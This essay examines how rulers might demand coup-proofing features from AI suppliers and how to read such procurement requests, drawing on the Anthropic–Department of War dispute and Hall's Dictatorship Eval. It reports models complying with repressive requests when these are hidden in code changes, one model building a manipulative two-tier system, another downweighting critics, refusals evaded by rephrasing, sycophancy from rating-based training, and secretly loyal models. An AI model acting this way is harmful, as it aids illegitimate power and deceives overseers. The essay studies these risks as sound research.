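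The data fit this account fairly well. They cover 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, and record purges in 320 of 3,200 years of rule. Leaders who came to power in a coup were more likely than others to purge during their first few years, when their risk of being overthrown was relatively low. Leaders in general purged more when the estimated risk of a successful coup was below the usual level for their country.

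An AI alarm is most likely to go off when officers are organising, but by Sudduth's reasoning a purge is riskiest when they are strong. A ruler who relies on the alarm could therefore act at a dangerous time. He might do better to ask for a forecast of when his officers will be too weak to resist. A supplier should not mistake such a request for ordinary personnel planning.

In 1999, Pakistani Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the new chief, and within 17 hours they had taken the key state buildings and arrested Sharif. Better surveillance would have helped Sharif only if it had revealed that the army would not carry out the dismissal. Lian (2026) writes in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing", because a regime's men can still shirk, defect or disobey.

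*Military purges and the recurrence of civil conflict* argues that purges deter unrest by showing opponents that the regime can identify and remove its enemies. That signal would be weaker if people could see that most of the victims had been loyal. *Purging Militaries* introduces a dataset of 1,007 military purges under 566 leaders between 1965 and 2005, which should allow better tests of these arguments.

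### Would an AI adviser tell him the truth?

Surveillance and purges also make people afraid to bring the ruler bad news. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) extend their earlier work on loyalty and competence to explain how this problem can get worse over time. In their model, the ruler chooses between a safe policy, which brings a certain loss, and a risky one, which brings no loss unless he is vulnerable, in which case he falls from power. He asks an adviser whether he is vulnerable. An able adviser who secretly sympathises with the opposition can tell him he is safe when he isn't.

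Repression makes a challenge less likely, but a new leader has more reason to kill a predecessor who is known for it, so a repressive ruler has more to fear from losing power. He therefore chooses less able advisers, because they are more loyal, and gets worse advice. Egorov and Sonin say he ends up in an "informational bubble".

Even honest advice is then much less useful. Suppose the ruler is vulnerable 30% of the time. If an honest adviser who is right 95% of the time says the ruler is safe, the chance that he is vulnerable is only about 2%. If the adviser is right 60% of the time, the chance is 22%.

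Egorov and Sonin report that before the 2022 invasion, Vladimir Putin ignored expert advice that did not fully support the war, and that he had given high-level posts to as many as seven former bodyguards. They call much of the evidence about his decision anecdotal. The model shows how a rational ruler could make such a mistake, but it does not establish that this happened in Moscow.

One clear advantage of an AI adviser is that nobody can frighten it. It can also check some facts without asking officials. If a general reports that 90% of his tanks work, a model with access to fuel records and satellite photographs could compare that figure with the number that leave the depot. A ruler might get a better picture of his army this way than from loyal generals.

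But for most questions, the model would depend on reports from the same frightened people. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how local officials hide trouble when the centre demands stability and exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. A model that summarises such reports may just make them sound more reliable.

Training can add another distortion. Developers often have people rate a model's answers, then train it to produce answers that get high ratings. If people prefer to hear that they are right, the model will tend to agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy. Niu cites 2023 research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that language models systematically agreed with users' views even when those views were wrong. Those models are now old, so the finding is better evidence of how the problem arises than of how common it is today.

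A ruler could make the problem much worse by having his own staff rate the model's answers. They would be unlikely to rate an answer highly if it said his war would fail, particularly if he might see their ratings. Their fear would then influence the model's answers, even though the model itself has no fear. The same would happen if he had technicians retrain it each time it contradicted him.

Niu compares this kind of training to a story from China's Qin dynasty. The chancellor, Zhao Gao, brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse, then had the officials who called it a deer prosecuted. He learned which officials would put obedience to him above the truth, but after that the emperor could not rely on anything they said.

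Whether AI corrects the ruler's information problem depends largely on how secure he is. A secure ruler could have outsiders test the model's forecasts against events, and keep using it when its forecasts were accurate but unwelcome. An insecure ruler will probably prefer a model whose forecasts match his views, though he may not see it that way. This expectation would be wrong if rulers who had recently purged their officers kept such outside tests and left the model alone when its forecasts contradicted their views.

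Bove and Rivera found that the risk of a coup was almost seven times higher in autocracies without an elected legislature than in those with one. They think this is partly because a legislature lets the ruler learn who is dissatisfied and bargain with them. Another reason may be that rulers who are already secure are more willing to allow a legislature. Still, a ruler who shuts legislators out may lose information about discontent that his AI cannot replace.

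### Power over what the ruler reads

No ruler can read everything his agencies collect, so somebody or something has to choose what reaches him. Egorov and Sonin point out that relying on another person's private information amounts to sharing power with that person. In what Niu calls the "Chancellor Trap", the ruler keeps the formal right to decide, but the practical power to govern moves to whoever selects the evidence and drafts the options.

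Niu's example is the Tang dynasty. After a major rebellion in the eighth century, the emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to prioritize some reports over others. An emperor with limited time dealt with whatever reached him first, so the eunuchs could influence him without forging anything. According to a later official history, the commissioners who held this post eventually became more powerful than the chancellor.

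With AI, this power could belong to an administrator who sets the rules for ranking reports, or to the supplier who trained the model that summarises them. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe officials using a government system for their own purposes. During a 2022 run on rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan, local officials reportedly switched depositors' pandemic health codes to red to stop them from travelling to protest. An administrator of the ruler's private channel could interfere more subtly, for example by ranking every report about one general last.

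When an AI system reports only to the ruler, its administrator can more easily remove reports, because nobody else can compare the summaries with the originals. The ruler could check for this by planting invented reports and seeing which ones arrive. If somebody is removing 20% of all reports at random, planting ten gives the ruler about an 89% chance of detecting it. But if the administrator removes only reports about one general, the test will fail unless a planted report names that general.

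An outside inspector who could read the original reports would be more likely to catch the administrator. But the inspector would also learn whom the ruler had been watching, so a ruler who is breaking the law is unlikely to allow the inspection. Such a ruler will more likely copy Asad and keep three or four private channels, each with its own staff and preferably its own model, and tell none of them what the others have reported.

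## How to tell coup-proofing from ordinary government requirements

An honest intelligence service and a ruler who wants to hide his surveillance of judges will both ask for software that runs on their own computers, where the supplier cannot see how they use it. Most of the requests predicted so far could also have an innocent purpose, so whoever answers one needs a way to judge it without knowing the buyer's intentions.

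Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* describes an official who asks an AI model to help "optimize citizen engagement scoring". This could be ordinary public administration or part of a system of repression, and the model may be unable to tell which. In March 2026 Hall tested five leading models on 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of past authoritarians. The Claude and ChatGPT models resisted every direct request. But when Hall asked for a small change to a program whose code made its repressive purpose plain, all five models nearly always complied. Someone who reads a contract one clause at a time can miss its purpose in the same way.

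### Four steps for reading a request

1. List what the government asks for, and write each item as a power that a particular office would get.
2. Find the legitimate reason for it.
3. Ask whether a narrower request would serve that reason.
4. Check who gains control of the system and who loses sight of what it does.

Suppose an interior ministry wants software that lets "authorised users correct the electoral roll". Anyone the ministry authorises could then strike off voters. The ministry has a legitimate reason to ask, because people die and move house. Under a narrower request, the software would only propose removals, and the electoral commission's staff would approve each one and write to the voter. If the commission used to manage the roll and publish the removals, the original request would give the ministry control, and opposition parties could no longer see who had been struck off.

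The powers to list are giving the system orders, retraining it, switching it off, reading its records, erasing them, and replacing the people who do any of these things. Procurement notices tend to describe features and leave out who will hold these powers, so the reader often has to ask.

Proposing a narrower version of the requirement is probably the most useful step, because the buyer has to respond to it. The ministry might answer that the commission has four employees and the election is in a month, and an outsider can check both claims. A refusal is more worrying if the narrower version would cause the buyer little trouble and would mainly remove the chance to misuse the system. Even then, the buyer may be refusing because a lawyer copied the clause from an old contract and nobody wants to reopen it.

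### One sign and several

Suppose 20 of 1,000 government buyers are helping a leader escape the legal limits on his power. Sixteen of them ask for a private copy of the model, but so do 392 of the 980 ordinary buyers, who want to protect secrets or keep working if the network fails. Only 16 of the 408 buyers who make this request are helping such a leader, so a supplier who receives it should put the chance at about 4%. These numbers are invented, but the chance will be similarly low for any request that many honest governments make.

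The buyer in this example also wants to bar outside inspectors from reading the system's records, which 60% of the worrying buyers and 15% of the ordinary ones ask for. He then asks for a single office to be able to give orders, retrain the model and erase the records, as do 50% of the worrying buyers and 10% of the ordinary ones. If the requests are otherwise unrelated, the chance that he is a worrying buyer rises to 14% with the request about inspectors and to 45% with the request for a single office.

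The requests are usually related. Many ordinary buyers who want a private copy are secret services, which also keep inspectors out. If 40% of the ordinary buyers with private copies close their records, the chance that a buyer is coup-proofing is about 6% after two requests and 23% after three. Five clauses that all follow from the need to keep secrets should therefore count as only slightly more evidence than one.

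Combinations of features suggest coup-proofing when secrecy, efficiency or military need cannot easily explain them together. One example is a system that puts the leader's orders above the law and keeps records that his own office can delete. Secrecy might justify keeping the records from the public, but not letting the person they might incriminate erase them. Another example is a tool that scores officials on how likely they are to disobey, bought shortly before an election by the office that can transfer them.

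Events outside the contract matter too. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government*, a 2025 essay critical of the Trump administration, argues that the same technology could shorten the queue for disability benefits or carry out a partisan programme of deregulation. It says the administration had fired independent inspectors general and avoided or ignored transparency and privacy requirements, and that the public should distrust any executive's use of AI under such conditions. The essay is opinion, but its general point is sound, because a clause that lets an inspector read the records does little if the government has dismissed the inspector.

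Some requests should lower suspicion because they remove powers that a leader planning an executive coup would want. For example, a buyer might ask that the auditor hold a copy of the records that the buyer cannot alter, or that the model refuse unlawful orders from everyone, including the leader.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

The best-documented case so far is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. The lawsuits put emails, memos and sworn statements from both sides on record, which is rare for a government purchase. The department answers to an elected president, and nothing in the case shows that he feared or planned a coup.

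The Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026, signed by its secretary, Pete Hegseth. It required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Anthropic's usage policy for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

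In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which would also lack the judgement of trained troops. He also objected to some legal uses of AI for surveillance. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of any person's life. He concluded, "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

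Hegseth had told Amodei at a meeting on 24 February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions, if it did not accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February. When the deadline came, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF" and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months, until the department switched to "a better and more patriotic service".

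### Applying the four steps

The department asked for permission to use Claude in two ways that the contract prohibited. That permission would have given it little additional technical control, because the prohibitions were only contractual. The District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce them through the software, see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it.

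The request had a legitimate reason. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their two limits only if the department called the company in real time to ask. An army could reasonably object to making that call during an attack. A milder problem arose in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

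The department could have left the two prohibitions in place and asked only that nobody at the company have a say in particular operations, which might have been enough. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said the company had never wanted a role in operational decisions. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose. Keeping the prohibitions would therefore have interfered little with its plans at the time. But a government can reasonably want future officials and legislators to be able to decide on such uses without a supplier's consent.

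The last step reveals less than one might expect. The department would have escaped a contractual limit, but Anthropic already could not see what the department did with Claude, so it would have lost no visibility. This clause also did not affect whether inspectors, courts and Congress could see what the department did.

The strategy also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not laid down in statute. The legitimate reason is speed, since the strategy lists slow testing, certification and contracting among the obstacles to remove. But if a safeguard such as an internal audit exists only in the department's own rules, the board could presumably waive it. A narrower version would exempt oversight rules from the board's power or require the board to report each waiver to an inspector.

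### What the courts decided

The department excluded Anthropic under two different laws, and two courts ruled differently. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court set aside the designation under the older law. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and wanted to make an example of it. She noted that the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on contract language. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Neither this ruling nor her earlier injunction required the department to keep buying from Anthropic. Lin (2026) wrote in March that the department could change suppliers as long as it did so lawfully.

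On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a 2018 procurement law. According to the opinions quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law does not require a bad motive, because its definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also accepted that the department could not keep using an old model forever, and that Anthropic shapes each new model's behaviour through training. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might stop Claude from performing national security work.

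Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforced limits on its product. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse argued that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile,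 the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force.

### Does coup-proofing explain it?

Two of the earlier predictions fit this case. One is that a ruler will resist limits set by another authority, and the department resisted Anthropic's. The other is that he will fear a supplier turning off his systems. Michael's memo recommending the exclusion warned that Anthropic might "attempt to disable" its model during a military operation.

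Most of the strategy is the opposite of what coup-proofing predicts. A ruler who fears his officers should want to keep the best planning models from them, but the strategy is to put leading models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel". He should accept an older or weaker model if he can control it, but the strategy calls for the newest ones within 30 days of their public release. He should also want his orders to come before the law, but the department asked only for lawful uses. That limit is weaker, though, if the department alone decides what counts as lawful.

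Democratic authority over suppliers explains the contract demand at least as well. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Thayer accepts that courts should review national security claims and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he thinks the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. An elected government with no fear of a coup could hold this view. (Whether a company or its model should be able to refuse a government is a separate matter.)

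Military effectiveness explains the demand for the newest models much better than it explains dropping Anthropic, whose model Hegseth himself said had "exquisite capabilities". At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true of every supplier's models, and Anthropic gave much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

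Another possible motive is retaliation, which Lin found and which would explain why the punishment went so far beyond ending a contract. Hegseth's post purported to bar every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. Publicly punishing one supplier can deter others from setting limits, which would also suit a ruler who wanted suppliers to depend on him. But officials punish critics for many reasons, including anger.

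Later contracts could help separate these explanations. Democratic authority over suppliers is the better explanation if the department lets inspectors and Congress examine how it uses AI, and accepts models that refuse unlawful orders from anyone, including the president. Coup-proofing would become more plausible if the department asked for systems that put the president's orders before the law, or gave forces around the capital separate systems that only his office could command. The January strategy includes neither measure.

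### China's content rules and its army

China's main rules for generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, took effect in August 2023. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

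A technical standard from February 2024 turned this into tests. The developer must have at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. The developer must also have at least 500 questions the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those it is tested on. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by training the model to avoid politics altogether.

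Censorship of the public explains these measures better than coup-proofing does, although a ruler who wants AI to serve him before anyone else might well write similar rules. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A ruler worried about a coup should care most about the models his officers and officials use internally. The measures also govern what a model may say but do not settle whose orders it should follow. Separate rules for internal government models that ranked the leader's orders above those of ministries and courts would be much stronger evidence of coup-proofing.

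Rules for the army are more relevant to coup-proofing. China's National Defence Law places the armed forces under the leadership of the Communist Party, and political officers serve alongside commanders to maintain the party's control. An AI system that helped command troops would presumably have to show the same political loyalty. This fits the prediction that rulers will want AI that answers to them before other institutions.

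The party might require military AI to be loyal to it even if no leader had ever feared a coup. It has insisted on controlling the army since long before AI existed, and any army wants its equipment to follow the chain of command. Loyalty to the party also differs from loyalty to its leader, although the difference may be small when one man dominates the party.

Recent purges in China's military could help test whether fear of disloyal officers drives its demand for AI. In October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the Communist Party had expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. If it does, AI specifications written after the purges should give the top leadership more control, keep capable planning tools from regional commanders, and require separate systems to monitor those commanders. If the specifications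 focus on speed, accuracy and resistance to jamming, military effectiveness is a better explanation.

### Police cameras after protests

The strongest statistical evidence about AI purchases concerns the Chinese police. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues (2023) asked whether local governments buy more facial recognition after unrest. They found 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 in a database of news reports, and matched them by place and date to records of almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019.

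Police bought more facial recognition, and more of the high-resolution cameras it needs, in the quarter after unrest in their area. Places with frequent protests may differ from others in wealth or other ways, so the researchers also used weather that makes crowds more likely to gather but has no obvious direct effect on what the police buy.

The study then used weather to test whether the technology worked. Weather that usually encourages protests led to less unrest in areas that had already bought more facial recognition. The companies also produced about 49% more software in the two years after they won a government contract.

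This is good evidence that the buyers were responding to unrest. It fits the prediction that governments will turn to machines when they have too few people they trust to control a crowd. But the unrest came from the public, and the study did not measure whether officials feared their own police or soldiers. Control of the public explains the purchases at least as well as coup-proofing does. So does ordinary policing, because almost any government has reasons to buy cameras after a riot. Local police chiefs may also buy them to protect their careers if their superiors blame them for disorder.

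Researchers could separate these explanations by looking at what agencies buy after trouble inside the state. If purchases rose after a general was arrested or a provincial leader was dismissed, at a time without public unrest, that would suggest fear of insiders. Researchers could also check where cameras were installed, since cameras in barracks and government offices, with a feed that bypasses the local police, fit coup-proofing much better than cameras in a public square.

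*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years when they have unrest at home. It found no such pattern in imports of AI from the United States. Some of these governments may have feared their armies as well as their publics, since the two dangers often occur together, but trade data cannot show which fear led to the purchase. Price and easy credit could also matter. Comparing importers that had just survived a coup attempt with importers that had only seen protests would be more informative.

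### An invented procurement notice

The interior ministry of an imaginary country wants an AI model for its police and civil servants. A presidential election is eight months away. The head of the national audit office was dismissed in the spring, and the president has not named a successor. The table applies the four steps to each requirement in the ministry's notice.

| Requirement | Legitimate reason | Narrower version | Who gains control or loses sight |
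|---|---|---|---|
| The model runs on ministry computers with no connection to the supplier | Protects investigations and keeps working if the network fails | None needed for secret work | The supplier can no longer see misuse or cut off the service |
| The model answers questions about explosives, nerve agents and shooting an armed person | Bomb disposal and hostage rescue | Limit these answers to trained units | Specialist police gain information and nobody loses sight |
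| New versions arrive within 30 days of public release | Better performance and security | Allow longer if tests find a fault | Little change |
| The ministry may use the model for any purpose the minister considers lawful | The supplier should not direct police operations | Any lawful purpose, with courts settling disputes | The minister becomes the judge of his own powers |
| The ministry may retrain the model without notice | Local languages and police forms | Keep a record of each change and repeat the safety tests | The ministry can remove refusals unseen |
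| The model ranks police officers and election staff by reliability | Bribery and leaks | Check declared assets, with an independent investigator | The ministry learns who might disobey |
| Instructions from the president's office override all others | A clear chain of command in an emergency | Lawful orders only, in a declared emergency | The president gains control over the police and the courts lose it |
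| The president's office keeps all records of use and may delete them | Protects informers | A sealed copy for a court, kept for a fixed time | Courts and auditors lose sight of everything |

The requirement about explosives and nerve agents is probably the most ordinary, though it looks the most alarming. A bomb disposal officer needs to know how a device works, and a commercial model may refuse to explain it. The supplier should ask which units need these answers and how the ministry will stop other staff from getting them, but the request is very weak evidence of whether the president wants to escape the law.

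The ministry wants new versions within 30 days, which is mildly reassuring because a ministry whose main aim was to control its model would need time to retrain each version. Running the model on the ministry's own computers is also normal for police work. If the notice contained nothing else, a supplier could treat it much like any other police contract.

The wording about lawful use needs a closer look because it allows "any purpose the minister considers lawful" rather than "any lawful purpose". This lets the minister decide what is lawful, whereas "any lawful purpose" would let the supplier point to a court ruling if the ministry broke the law. The wording may just be careless drafting, so the supplier should propose "any lawful purpose" and see whether the ministry objects.

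The main concern is three requirements that look like routine administration. The ranking would identify election staff who might refuse an order, the president's office could give that order through a system that places the office above everyone else, and the same office could then erase the record. Catching corrupt officers doesn't explain why the president should control the records, and protecting informers doesn't explain why he should override the courts. The requirements are more worrying because the audit office has no head and an election is eight months away.

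They also change how the ordinary requirements look. Once the model runs on the ministry's own computers, nobody outside the ministry can see or stop the ranking. If the ministry could also retrain the model without notice, it would be able to remove any refusal that got in the way. Each of these requests would be easy to defend on its own.

None of this proves that the president plans an executive coup. An official may have copied the clauses from a counter-terrorism contract, where some of them make more sense. The supplier can find out more by offering the narrower versions. If the ministry agrees to check declared assets instead of ranking staff, give a court a sealed copy of the records, and drop the president's priority over other users, it keeps nearly everything it needs to fight crime, and the main remaining worry is the vacancy at the audit office. If it concedes everything except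 the ranking of election staff and the power to delete records, it has kept powers that police work doesn't require, and the supplier has good reason not to sign.

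## Which model behaviour would blunt these demands

If a supplier turns down the hypothetical interior ministry, a competitor may take the contract instead. If the supplier signs and the model runs on the ministry's own computers, the supplier cannot stop an unlawful order, and the main remaining obstacle may be how the model responds. A developer could train a model to follow the law, to serve an office and not the person who holds it, to refuse to help anyone take or keep power illegitimately, to refuse to build hidden loyalties into other models, or to answer every authorised overseer truthfully. Each behaviour would hinder some of a ruler's demands but not others.

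### Following the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer work as well as a human expert, should obey their users only within the law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever that would benefit the person they serve. A henchman would still obey a law when breaking it would do that person more harm than good, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would hurt him far more than the time saved would help.

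An AI henchman avoids crimes that might get its master into trouble, so it could behave lawfully for years. That reason disappears once he is about to control the police and the courts. A law-following model would need to be averse to breaking the law whether or not punishment is likely. *Law-Following AI* makes its strongest case for using such models in government work, partly because immunity rules often shield officials and the state from being held to account afterwards.

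The proposal builds on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this law assumes agents have their own duty to obey the law and remain accountable for breaking it. A clerk who falsifies the electoral roll on a minister's orders can go to prison. Software currently has no such duty, so a leader who replaces the clerk with software gets the same work from something that has no legal reason to refuse.

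This behaviour directly opposes the demand for AI that puts the ruler before the law. An AI that behaved this way would refuse to help a president who wants opposition voters struck off the electoral roll, or a colonel who wants a plan for seizing the radio station. O'Keefe and his co-authors care most about obedience to central parts of constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law, and they would let an agent take some actions that might turn out to be illegal.

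Law-following doesn't stop a model from meeting a ruler's demand when the demand is legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that laws written for people may not cover actions that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a manager can legally judge how reliable one employee is. Using AI to rank every election official by how likely they are to disobey may also be legal, and it would be far more useful to a leader planning an executive coup.

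Many laws also depend on intent. Officials routinely remove dead voters from the electoral roll, but removing a name to rig the election is a crime, and the model may be given only the name. Law-following therefore blunts the demand for AI that watches insiders much less than it blunts the demand for AI that obeys unlawful orders.

### Serving the office

A model could treat a president's instructions as coming from the presidency, and follow them only while he holds that office and only within its powers. When he left, the model would take instructions from his successor. This is the opposite of personal loyalty, but it would also protect a lawful ruler from his officers. When Sharif dismissed Musharraf as Pakistan's army chief in 1999, an army AI system with this behaviour would have taken orders from Musharraf's replacement, if it accepted the dismissal as valid. A ruler who fears only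 a coup by his officers should therefore be fairly willing to accept a model that behaves this way.

Checking who gave an order is a weak defence against an executive coup because the person giving the orders does hold the office. His instructions arrive from the right account through the right channel, so the model would detect the problem only by checking whether they exceed his powers. The model also needs a reliable way to know who holds the office. After a disputed election, two people may claim the presidency, and a model that relied on the government's staff directory would obey whoever could edit it.

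OpenAI's rules for settling conflicts between instructions would not produce this behaviour by themselves. The *Model Spec* (2025) puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds an application on the model, then those of the user. If the president's office wrote the developer instructions for a government-wide system, they would outrank the instructions of every official who used it, except where they conflicted with OpenAI's rules. That ranking is sensible for a shop's customer service program, but in a government it could give the president much of the priority he would otherwise have to demand.

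### Refusing to help concentrate power

Anthropic's model specification for Claude, which it calls a constitution, includes a rule that goes beyond the law. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, quotes the passage, under which Claude should refuse to "assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ...", even when Anthropic asks, just as a soldier "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". General Ammar's refusal in Tunisia is close to the soldier's refusal in this example.

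OpenAI makes related commitments in its 2025 Model Spec, which rules out using its models for "persecution or mass surveillance" and for "eroding participation in civic processes". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that version with the one OpenAI published on 29 October 2026 and found these red lines unchanged. The red lines appear in an introduction that OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers, so their effect on a model depends largely on more specific rules and on training.

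A rule about legitimacy could catch the slow takeovers that Goldsmith left out of his count of sudden, illegal power grabs. A leader who controls the legislature can abolish term limits, pack the courts and postpone elections without breaking any law. But people disagree about what is illegitimate. A president who dismisses several judges may be removing corrupt ones or the last ones who could rule against him, and the model may have to decide which from one draft letter.

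The table gives the likely response of a model with only one of these three behaviours. These are judgements that nobody has measured.

| Order | Follows the law | Serves the office | Refuses to help with illegitimate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president illegally orders opposition voters removed from the roll | Refuses | May comply | Refuses |
| A new law lets the president postpone the election, and he stops the preparations | Complies | Complies | Probably refuses |
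| The president's office legally ranks election staff by likely disobedience | Complies | Complies | Refuses if it recognises the purpose |
| A president who won fairly lawfully dismisses corrupt judges | Complies | Complies | May refuse by mistake |

A developer who wanted to catch the orders in the second and third rows would have to accept some mistakes like the one in the fourth.

### Refusing to build hidden loyalties

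Somebody who wants a secretly loyal model may use an existing model to write the training examples, change the training program or mislead the inspectors. If the model refused, he would have to do this work himself or involve more people, each of whom could report him. Such refusals would hinder company insiders and elected leaders who cannot demand obedience openly. A ruler who fears his supplier should want everyone else's models to refuse such work.

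Some of Hall's scenarios resemble this kind of work. Gemini complied with a request for a system that would give executives honest answers and ordinary users manipulated ones. A version of ChatGPT wrote guidelines that gave less weight to sources critical of OpenAI, although it warned that this might be viewpoint discrimination.

Building a hidden loyalty into a model can look like ordinary product work, because developers constantly adjust which sources a model relies on and how it answers different users. The culprit can divide the job into harmless-looking pieces, and he needs only one capable model to comply. Refusing to help build hidden loyalties also does nothing about those that already exist. If the model inspecting the training program is secretly loyal to the culprit, it may approve his changes.

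### Answering overseers truthfully

A ruler who wants surveillance reports to reach only him would have trouble with a model that truthfully told a court or an auditor whom it had been watching. OpenAI's current rules cover part of this. According to Mowshowitz, they require the model to support oversight and correction, make its actions easy to follow, and flag evidence that somebody has compromised its oversight.

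But that kind of oversight is human control of the AI, which differs from a legislature's oversight of a ministry. A model could disclose everything to the ministry's administrators and still give a legislator no information. Somebody has to decide who counts as an authorised overseer, and a president who can dismiss the auditor can probably also revoke the auditor's authorisation.

A model also generally cannot remember its earlier sessions or what other copies did unless somebody gives it the records. If the president's office has deleted them, a truthful model can only tell the auditor that it does not know. As a safeguard, truthfulness therefore depends on good record-keeping more than the other behaviours do. It would still stop a ruler from using the model to write false reports for inspectors. A buyer who wanted such reports would have to ask for a model that lies to inspectors, which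 is harder to defend than asking for secrecy.

### The Dictatorship Eval and other tests

Models do not always follow the rules their developers publish. Hall's Dictatorship Eval of March 2026 tested the five models on 138 scenarios at six levels of difficulty, which included open requests, euphemistic ones, longer conversations, documents and finally changes to existing programs. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every open request, Gemini resisted most, Grok complied with about half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%.

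Euphemisms made all the models somewhat more compliant. When the request unfolded over a conversation, DeepSeek complied every time and Grok resisted much less, while Claude and ChatGPT still resisted every time. But when only the surrounding code showed the request's purpose, all five models complied almost every time, including those that had resisted most at the other levels. In one rare exception, Claude declined to improve code for targeting political dissidents.

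Hall had other AI models score the responses from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as resistance. Hall rotated the judges so that no model scored its own answers. Hall planned to compare a sample with human ratings but had not yet done so. The difference between DeepSeek and Claude on open requests is large enough that human ratings would probably confirm it, but they might not confirm small differences between models.

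The result on code matters most for a leader who wants to replace officials. A ministry that automates the electoral roll will ask for hundreds of small changes to a program, few of which will mention the opposition. Hall concludes that models need to get better at recognising what they are helping to build, and that governments and companies must then decide when models should refuse.

A determined official can also rephrase a refused request and try again. Suppose a plan needs 20 separate tasks and the model refuses each request 30% of the time. If the official can ask only once per task, the chance that all 20 go through is less than 0.1%. If he gets three tries at each and the outcomes are independent, it rises to about 58%. These figures are invented, but a test that makes each request only once will overstate the protection against someone who can keep trying.

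Developers have since replaced the models Hall tested. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a commentary on later results for 20 models, gives a refusal rate of 91% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for Llama 4 Maverick. If the 91% includes changes to code, it is a great improvement on March, but the overall rate doesn't show whether it does. According to the commentary, training a model to refuse a dictator also makes it refuse useful work. A fair test of that complaint would include ordinary government requests that resemble the suspicious ones.

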